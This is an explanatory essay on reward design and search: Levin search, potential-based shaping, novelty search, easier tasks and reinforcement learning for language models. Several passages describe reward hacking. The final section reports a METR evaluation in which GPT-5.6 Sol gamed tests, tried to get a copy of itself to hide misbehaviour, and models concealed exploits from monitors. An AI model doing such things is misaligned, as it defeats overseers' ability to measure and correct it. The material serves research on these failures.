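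For example, a program might copy the expected answers from the file where the tester keeps them. Its chance of passing is then 1 for every m, so more tests of the same kind will not expose it.

If a program that exploits the weak reward signal is shorter than the right one and runs equally fast, Levin search finds it first. With 15 bits for the exploit and 30 for the right program, the search takes about 33,000 times as long to reach the right program. Memorising the answers is less of a danger, because a table of answers to 254 yes-or-no tests normally takes about 254 bits, and the search would find the 30-bit program long before it.

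Something similar happened with the earlier repair systems. Long and Rinard report that most of those systems' patches deleted functions of the program without fixing the defect. Deleting code is a small change, and the patched program passes the tests if none of them covers the missing function.

### Credit for partial results

So far, the check has applied only to finished programs. Checking partial results can save far more computation. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) gives the example of a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A blind search takes about 5 × 10^19 trials on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500.

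The same arithmetic applies to programs. Finding a 40-bit program in a single search takes up to 2^40 trials, or about 10^12. If the program consists of four 10-bit stages and someone can check each stage separately, the search takes at most 4 · 2^10 trials, or about 4,000. In general, an l-bit program with q equal stages takes up to q · 2^(l/q) trials, so the 40-bit program would take up to about 2 million trials with two stages and 256 with eight.

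This calculation assumes that the searcher knows where each stage begins and ends, that each check is exact, and that a finished stage stays finished. In Simon's safe, for example, the searcher never has to turn a dial again after it clicks.

Simon illustrates the value of lasting progress with two watchmakers who build watches of 1,000 parts. One watchmaker's unfinished watch falls apart whenever the phone rings, while the other builds stable groups of ten parts and loses only the group he is working on. If there is a 1 percent chance of a call each time a part is added, Simon estimates that the first watchmaker takes about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch.

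Searching in separate stages takes more tests in total. To keep the overall risk at 1 percent, each of the four stages can carry a risk of only 0.25 percent. If each test exposes a wrong candidate 10 percent of the time, each stage needs about 130 tests, for a total of 520, compared with 324 for a single 40-bit search. The designer needs 60 percent more tests, but the search needs about 270 million times fewer trials.

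In *A Few Notes on Multiple Theories and Conceptual Jump Size*, Grace Solomonoff relays a suggestion for building partial credit into Levin search. When the task is to reproduce some data, the search could give a program more time whenever it prints another correct bit.

### Clues that mislead

Partial credit is often inexact. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2024), in *Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search*, consider a tree that branches in two at every node and has a single solution among its 2^100 endpoints at depth 100. At depth 50, 1,000 nodes carry a clue, and the solution lies below one of them. Finding all the clues and then searching below each takes about 1,001 · 2^51 steps, or 2 × 10^18, compared with about 10^30 without clues. If only the correct node carried a clue, the search would take about 2 · 2^51 steps, so the 999 misleading clues make it about 500 times longer.

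These clues work like a check with 40 bits of discriminating power, since they pass 999 of the 2^50 nodes at that depth, or about one in 2^40. Each false pass costs another search of about 2^50 steps. More generally, if a search for l bits has a k-bit check halfway, its cost is roughly

2^(l/2) + 2^(l−k)

The first term is the number of steps the search takes with an exact check, and the second is the number spent following up false passes. With k = 0, the check passes everything and the search takes about 2^l steps again. Each extra bit of discriminating power halves the second term, but once k reaches about l/2, further bits save few steps.

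No search can avoid this cost in general. Orseau and colleagues place the solution at random among the nodes at most *a* steps below any of *q* clues. They prove that every search visits at least (*q* + 1) · 2^(*a*−1) nodes on average, even if it knows where all the clues are.

Their own algorithm, √LTS, starts a new search at every node it visits and divides its time among these searches according to weights, which can be higher for nodes with clues. In the best case, q well-placed clues reduce a search of T steps to about q · T^(1/q), the same saving as with exact stages. If clues are everywhere, they don't shorten the search, and with equal weights for infinitely many clues the algorithm may never find the solution. Giving each new clue less weight than the one before prevents this failure, and the guarantee is at most a logarithmic factor worse than without clues.

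Misleading rewards can slow a greedy search much more. According to Orseau and colleagues, methods such as the game-playing program AlphaZero spend most of their time below the first node with a high reward. If that reward is misleading, recovering can take time doubly exponential in the depth of the solution.

Orseau and colleagues left open where the weights should come from. *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Tuero, Buro and colleagues, 2026) derives them from the structure of the search tree and from learned estimates of the distance to the goal, so nobody has to specify the stages by hand.

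### What each extra bit costs

The length of the right program therefore determines how much computation the search takes, how much data it needs and how well the reward has to distinguish the right program from wrong ones. The table uses a 1 percent risk, with tests that expose a wrong program 10 percent of the time.

| Program length | Candidate programs | Discriminating power needed | Tests needed |
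|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 10^6 | 27 bits | 185 |
| 30 bits | 10^9 | 37 bits | 254 |
| 40 bits | 10^12 | 47 bits | 324 |
| 100 bits | 10^30 | 107 bits | 740 |

Each extra bit of program length doubles the number of candidates but requires only one more bit of discriminating power and about seven more tests. In universal induction, the data also serve as the check, so about l informative bits are enough for both purposes. A learner that has only a reward must get all of this information from the reward.

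Even with a perfect check, the search has to try up to 2^l candidates unless it gets credit for partial results or uses a language in which the right program is shorter.

A better language also leaves fewer programs for the reward signal to rule out. Ray Solomonoff, in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, notes that describing solutions in half as many bits increases their probabilities to their square roots. If experience with earlier problems makes this possible, a 40-bit program shrinks to 20 bits, and the search takes about a million trials instead of 10^12. The check then needs 20 fewer bits of discriminating power, or about 140 fewer of the tests in the table.

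This second saving requires that wrong programs pass tests no more often than before. A search guided by experience mostly proposes programs that resemble earlier solutions, and the wrong ones may pass tests much more often than random programs do. The same caution applies to the version of Levin's method that Achille and Soatto analyse, in which a large language model proposes the programs. The model may need far fewer attempts to find the right program, but its wrong attempts may be harder to detect.

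## How can a poor reward signal be repaired?

When a reward gives too little guidance, designers often add smaller rewards for progress. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, used this method to train an agent to balance a bicycle and drive it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent received extra reward for driving towards the goal but no penalty for driving away from it. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it collected the extra reward whenever the circle took it towards the goal and lost none of it on the way back.

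Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the problem to a bicycle moving along a row of four positions that leads to a goal. The bicycle loses 1 point for each step along the row and earns 100 for the last step, into the goal. With a bonus of 3 for each step to the right along the row, a step right earns 2 and a step back still loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes right and back again. If later points count as much as early ones, it can collect more by doing this forever than by going to the goal.

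### A bonus that cancels out

Klassen's slides explain a 1999 paper of the same name, in which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer gives every state s of the environment a number Φ(s), its potential. For a move from s to s′, the agent then receives the extra reward

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, so a reward t steps from now counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one.

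In the row of four positions, let the potentials be 0, 3, 6 and 9, with 9 at the goal as well, and let γ be 1. A step right still earns a bonus of 3, but a step left now loses an extra 3. Going right and back loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus. From the left end, the direct trip earns 97 points without the bonus and 106 with it. A trip with one step back earns 95 without it and 104 with it. Every trip to the goal gains the same 9 points, so the direct one is still the best.

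The same thing happens with discounting. Over a run of T steps, the bonuses add up to

Σₜ γ^t · [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γ^T · Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero wherever a run can end, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent has no influence on where it starts. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent moves from a state with potential 5 to one with potential 8, and then the run ends. The two bonuses are 2.2 and −8, and 2.2 + 0.9 · (−8) is −5. If the agent goes back once before finishing, the bonuses are 2.2, −3.5, 2.2 and −8, which also come to −5 after discounting.

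The potential has to be zero in every state where a run can end, because no later step can cancel any potential left over. If a run could end either at the goal or in a ditch, and the ditch had a potential of 50, the agent might prefer the ditch.

Any choice of Φ that respects this condition leaves the best policy unchanged. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other kind of added reward can make an inferior policy the best one in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged. But preserving the best policy also preserves the faults of the original reward, so if that reward is highest in the wrong place, a good potential function will only get the agent there sooner.

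### Why a safe bonus can still slow learning

The ideal potential is the highest total reward the agent can expect from each state. With this potential, the best action in every state has an expected reward of zero after the bonus, and every worse action has a negative expected reward, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. But a designer who knew these values would already have solved the task, so in practice Φ is an estimate. For a grid in which 80 percent of moves succeed, Ng and his co-authors estimated Φ as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

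A bad estimate can't change the best policy, but it can greatly delay the agent in finding it, because the bonus acts as a set of first guesses that the agent has to correct from experience. Many learning algorithms store Q-values, which are estimates of the future reward for each action in each state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that a learner with the bonus makes the same changes to its Q-values as a learner without it whose Q-values start out higher by Φ(s). Almost all such learners choose actions by comparing Q-values within one state, so the two also behave identically.

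If the guesses are too low, the agent tends to repeat whatever it tried first, because that looks better than anything it has not tried. Wiewiora notes that the agent can then take time exponential in the number of states and actions to find the goal even once. With optimistic guesses, it takes only polynomial time, at least in deterministic environments.

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that learning can depend heavily on the initial Q-values, even with a perfect potential function. An agent given such a function had to cross a 25-by-25 grid from one corner to the opposite one. It learned quickly when its Q-values started at 0, but had not converged after 100,000 training steps when they started at 1 or −1. Starting at 1 makes every untried action look better than the best one, so the agent has to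 try them all, sometimes repeatedly.

To fix this, Müller and Kudenko add the same constant to the potential of every state except terminal states. This doesn't change how those states rank by potential. In a second experiment, with a potential based on distance and a reward only at the goal, they tried three initial Q-values. For each, only the matching constant led to convergence within 250,000 steps.

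The remedy was less reliable when the agent lost 1 point per step instead of earning a reward at the goal. With γ at 0.95 and Q-values starting at 0, the matching constant is −20. The potential at the end of a run is still zero, so the agent earned a bonus of about 20 for ending a run anywhere, including when the experimenters cut it off after 250 steps. Some agents learned very quickly, but others with identical settings kept returning to the place where an earlier run had stopped and never converged before training ended.

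Discounting can also make the bonus for a small improvement negative. With γ at 0.95, a move from a potential of 10 to 10.5 gives a bonus of 0.95 · 10.5 − 10 = −0.025, which penalizes the agent slightly for progress.

Perhaps for these reasons, many engineers do without the guarantee. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have added simpler rewards directly. Most studies that found faster learning with potentials, it reports, used grids or other small systems.

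### Searching for novelty

*Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) reports that rewarding an agent for getting closer to its goal often fails because the agent gets stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes the score worse. For example, a robot in a maze may enter a dead end that stops just short of the goal, and it then has to move away from the goal before it can reach it.

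In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) responded by removing the goal from the score. They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. In one version, the fitness function was how close the robot was to the goal when its time ran out. In another, which they call novelty search, a robot scored well if it ended up far from where other robots had. Its score was the average distance from its final position to the nearest final positions among the current robots and an archive of earlier ones. A third version gave scores at random.

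The table shows how many runs produced a robot that reached the goal. A run on the first two mazes could test up to 250,000 robots.

| Maze | Novelty | Distance to goal | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

On the hard maze, the distance to the goal was no more useful as a reward than a random number. On the medium maze, it led to the goal every time, but took an average of 56,334 robots, compared with 18,274 for novelty search. It also produced larger networks, averaging 67 connections to novelty search's 25.

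Novelty search escapes dead ends because a place stops being novel once enough robots have ended there. Many different networks send the robot to the same place, so there are far fewer places to cover than networks to try. Novelty search still needs a check for whether the robot has reached the goal, but this check can be sparse because it doesn't have to guide the search.

Novelty search depends heavily on the maze's walls. In the open maze, the robot could leave and always find a new place to stop by wandering off in a slightly different direction, and it learned little about getting through the maze. Lehman and Stanley say that novelty search is not a panacea, although the distance score did no better in the open maze.

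Someone also has to decide which behaviours count as different. The final position worked well for a maze, and the method did about as well when Lehman and Stanley recorded 200 positions along the route instead. But there is no similarly useful way to compare behaviours for the 40-bit string with a reward only for an exact match. If every string counts as a different behaviour, searching for novelty just means never repeating a string, which gives the search no direction.

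### Demonstrations and easier tasks

A demonstration can provide far more information than a score. Suppose a robot has to choose the right one of 4 moves at each of 20 steps. There are 4^20, or 2^40, possible sequences, so watching the right one once provides all 40 bits needed to identify it. A random attempt succeeds with probability 2^−40, so learning whether it succeeded provides only about 4 × 10^−11 bits on average.

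In *Learning From Demonstration*, Schaal points out that people rarely try to learn a task from scratch, because they get their first ideas from instruction or from watching others. He studied how a demonstration could set a learner's starting values, including its Q-values, before reinforcement learning begins. By Wiewiora's theorem, raising all the starting Q-values in a state by the same amount has the same effect as a potential-based bonus. A demonstration can also show which action to take in that state, which a potential can't do directly.

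But a demonstration covers only the situations the demonstrator met, and the learner may end up in others as soon as it makes a mistake. Demonstrations also require somebody who can do the task.

Easier tasks help by raising the learner's success rate enough to make each result informative. Suppose a task has ten steps and the learner gets each one right half the time. It completes the task once in 1,024 attempts, and each result conveys about 0.011 bits. If a teacher completes the first seven steps and leaves the learner the last three, it succeeds once in eight attempts and each result conveys 0.54 bits, about fifty times as much. Once the learner has mastered those three steps, the teacher can leave it the last six, and its success rate again starts at about one in eight.

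This works only if the teacher knows how to divide up the task. Lehman and Stanley object that designing such a series takes detailed knowledge of the problem, and that for ambitious goals nobody may be able to identify the intermediate steps beforehand. Schmidhuber's search for the Towers of Hanoi program depended on thirty easier tasks that he had to choose himself.

### Language models scored on the final answer

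Some tasks are hard to demonstrate but easy to check. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, gives the examples of math problems, where an answer can be compared with a known result, and code patches, which can be run against tests. The model tries its own approach, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

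*F-GRPO* (2026) describes the standard setup, in which the model writes N complete answers to each problem. A correct answer typically earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0 or −1, regardless of the reasoning. GRPO, the usual training method, then compares each answer's reward with the group average. Suppose one answer out of 16 is correct and wrong answers earn 0. The average is 1/16, so the correct answer is 15/16 above it and each wrong one is 1/16 below. Training makes the model more likely to write the correct answer and less likely to write the others. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are correct, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

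So the amount the model can learn depends heavily on how often it already succeeds. At a success rate of 50 percent, almost every group of 16 contains both right and wrong answers. At 10 percent, 81 percent of groups do. This falls to 15 percent of groups at a success rate of 1 percent, and to 1.6 percent at a rate of 0.1 percent. At one success in a million, the model would write about a million answers before training had a single correct one to reinforce. (These figures are plain arithmetic.)

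Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested ways to train a model that never succeeds at first. On a graph-search task, they tried denser rewards, incentives for varied answers, and better ways of assigning credit to parts of an answer. None of these got training started. When they added easier examples to the training data, the model eventually solved the original hard task with the same learning algorithm. They tested only one kind of task, and wrote their own versions of several methods because no official code was available.

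*POPE* (2026) makes hard problems easier by giving the model the beginning of a known solution and telling it to continue from there. The beginning is just long enough for some attempts to succeed. If no beginning is enough, the method uses one of random length, shorter than a quarter of the solution. The model trains on the same problems with and without this help, and *POPE* reports that what the model learns with help often carries over to problems without it.

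Easy problems can also do harm. *POPE* found that as a model begins to solve some easy problems in training, it gets worse at solving other, hard ones. Easier examples helped in Prakash and Buvanesh's work, but those came from the same task as the hard ones. An easy problem is less useful for learning a hard one when the two share no steps.

### Partial credit and scores for each step

*T1* (2026) describes a different solution for agents that carry out long tasks on a computer's command line. At first, an agent received a reward only for completing the whole task. Many tasks were too hard to complete, and an attempt that met some of the requirements earned zero, just like one that met none. Each task already contained many separate checks, and the new reward counted how many of them the agent passed.

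This kind of partial credit can distinguish between failed attempts only if some pass more checks than others. It also lacks the guarantee of a potential-based bonus. If nine of ten checks are easy and the tenth is the point of the task, an agent can get 90 percent of the reward without doing what the designer wanted.

The checks in *T1* apply to results, but a designer could also score each step of the reasoning to show where an attempt went wrong. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the first mistake is in step 13. Scoring only the final answer makes all 20 steps less likely, including the 12 good ones. Scoring each step can penalise the mistake without making those 12 less likely.

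One such score is the change in the model's chance of eventually reaching the right answer. This is a potential-based bonus with that chance as the potential. For example, if the chance starts at 30 percent, rises to 50 percent after a good step and falls to 10 percent after a mistake, the two bonuses are 0.2 and −0.4. The potential drops to zero when the attempt ends, whether it succeeds or fails, so the last bonus is −0.1. The bonuses add up to −0.3, which is the negative of the starting potential, and they would add up to the same total if the attempt succeeded. Errors in the estimated chances would therefore not change which policy is best, as long as the same partial solution always gets the same estimate.

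One way to estimate these chances is to have the model finish the solution several times from each point and count its successes. With 16 continuations from each of 20 points, this takes 320 additional partial attempts per solution. If none succeeds, every estimate is zero, and so is every bonus. That would explain why denser rewards and better credit assignment didn't help in Prakash and Buvanesh's experiments.

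A second neural network could instead judge how good each step looks, which takes less computation, but *What Broke & Why* prefers checks by a program because a neural network can be fooled. A model rewarded separately for every step that looks good may also learn to write many such steps without getting closer to the answer, much like the bicycle that rode in circles.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

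Since training has to start from attempts that succeed, researchers disagree about whether it can give a model new abilities. They usually measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If a single answer to a problem is correct with probability p, then pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If training raises p from 5 to 60 percent, someone who asks once benefits greatly, but the untrained model already had a 96 percent chance of giving at least one correct answer in 64.

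*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes the question as still open. It cites findings that base models, which lack this training, catch up with trained models when both may give many answers. This suggests that training mostly makes a model more likely to write solutions it could already find, and often makes its answers less varied.

It also cites work that gets similar gains without any training, by choosing answers in a way that exaggerates the base model's preferences. Suppose the model gives a right answer 40 percent of the time and two wrong ones 30 percent each. Raising these probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling them increases the right answer's share to 61 percent. If a wrong answer were the most likely, the procedure would favour that one instead. On one set of mathematical problems, this method's results were close to those of GRPO.

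*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small math model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before training and right afterwards. In the test before training, the model always chose the most likely next word or symbol. When the base model instead drew 64 random answers to each problem, it solved all 29 at least once. Its average success rate on a single random answer was 23.5 percent, so these problems were already within its ability, and the result doesn't show what happens with much harder ones. The study also found that short training mostly improved the format of the answers, while longer training also modestly improved the reasoning itself.

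*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that training improves a model on small tasks it can already solve, and that the model then combines those skills into longer solutions that the base model did not produce. It cites researchers who found large gains in pass@k on artificial tasks designed to separate basic skills from the ability to combine them.

Both sides could be right. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raises the success rate for each step to 90 percent, the model solves the long problem about 4 percent of the time. Training has only made each step more reliable, but in practice the ability to solve the whole problem is new. Training directly on the long problem could not have achieved this, because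 the model would almost never have earned a reward.

The argument that training can't extend a model's abilities also relies on a distinction between choices inside and outside the base model's distribution, which is hard to maintain. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports the claim that training never introduces choices outside that distribution. But a language model normally gives every possible next word some probability, so "outside" can only mean too unlikely to appear in practice. According to the survey, the current consensus is that training makes success more frequent where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the limit of the model's competence.

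### Correcting the reward afterwards

All of these methods can fail if the check at the end is wrong, and then the designer has to correct the check itself. Randløv and Alstrøm noticed a problem because the bicycle was going in circles. They could not have noticed it from the reward alone, since the agent was earning plenty of it. Correction works when the designer has evidence that doesn't come through the reward, and the theorem about corrupted rewards doesn't apply when such evidence is available.

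An agent may keep behaving as a poor reward signal taught it to, even after the signal is corrected. Müller and Kudenko warn that changing a potential function during training is difficult, because the existing Q-values may be too high or too low for the new one. The designer may have to choose between restarting training and waiting for the agent to unlearn what the old signal rewarded.

With capable language models, the fault can be hard to detect and hard to correct for even after it is detected. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the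 model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up.

METR wanted to estimate the model's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The result depended mostly on how it scored the cheating:

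- If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's standard rule, the estimate is 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards those attempts, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks have no data left.
- If cheating counts as success, the estimate is over 270 hours.

The same attempts thus give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 20. METR does not consider any of them robust, and the highest is far beyond the range its tasks can measure reliably. METR also notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says it did not change any conclusions because of this review.

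These attempts distorted a measurement. In training, a scorer that counted them as successes would have made them more frequent.

Penalising the cheating that a designer detects may not remove the rest. Suppose honest work on a hard task earns 0.3 on average, and an exploit earns 1 unless a monitor catches it, in which case it earns 0. An obvious exploit that the monitor catches 90 percent of the time earns 0.1 on average, so training makes it rarer. A concealed exploit that the monitor catches 20 percent of the time earns 0.8, so training favours it over honest work. If the model switched from the obvious exploit to the concealed one and cheated just as often, detected cases would fall by 78 percent, and a designer who saw only that number would think the penalty had worked.

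METR raises the concern that future models might learn to avoid detection. It finds it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were fairly easy to see, and says it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer of them. OpenAI had told METR of incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, since penalising that reasoning could encourage the model to hide its intentions. But METR says an ordinary evaluation before release cannot establish whether a model has become better behaved or only better at evading the monitor, because this would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.
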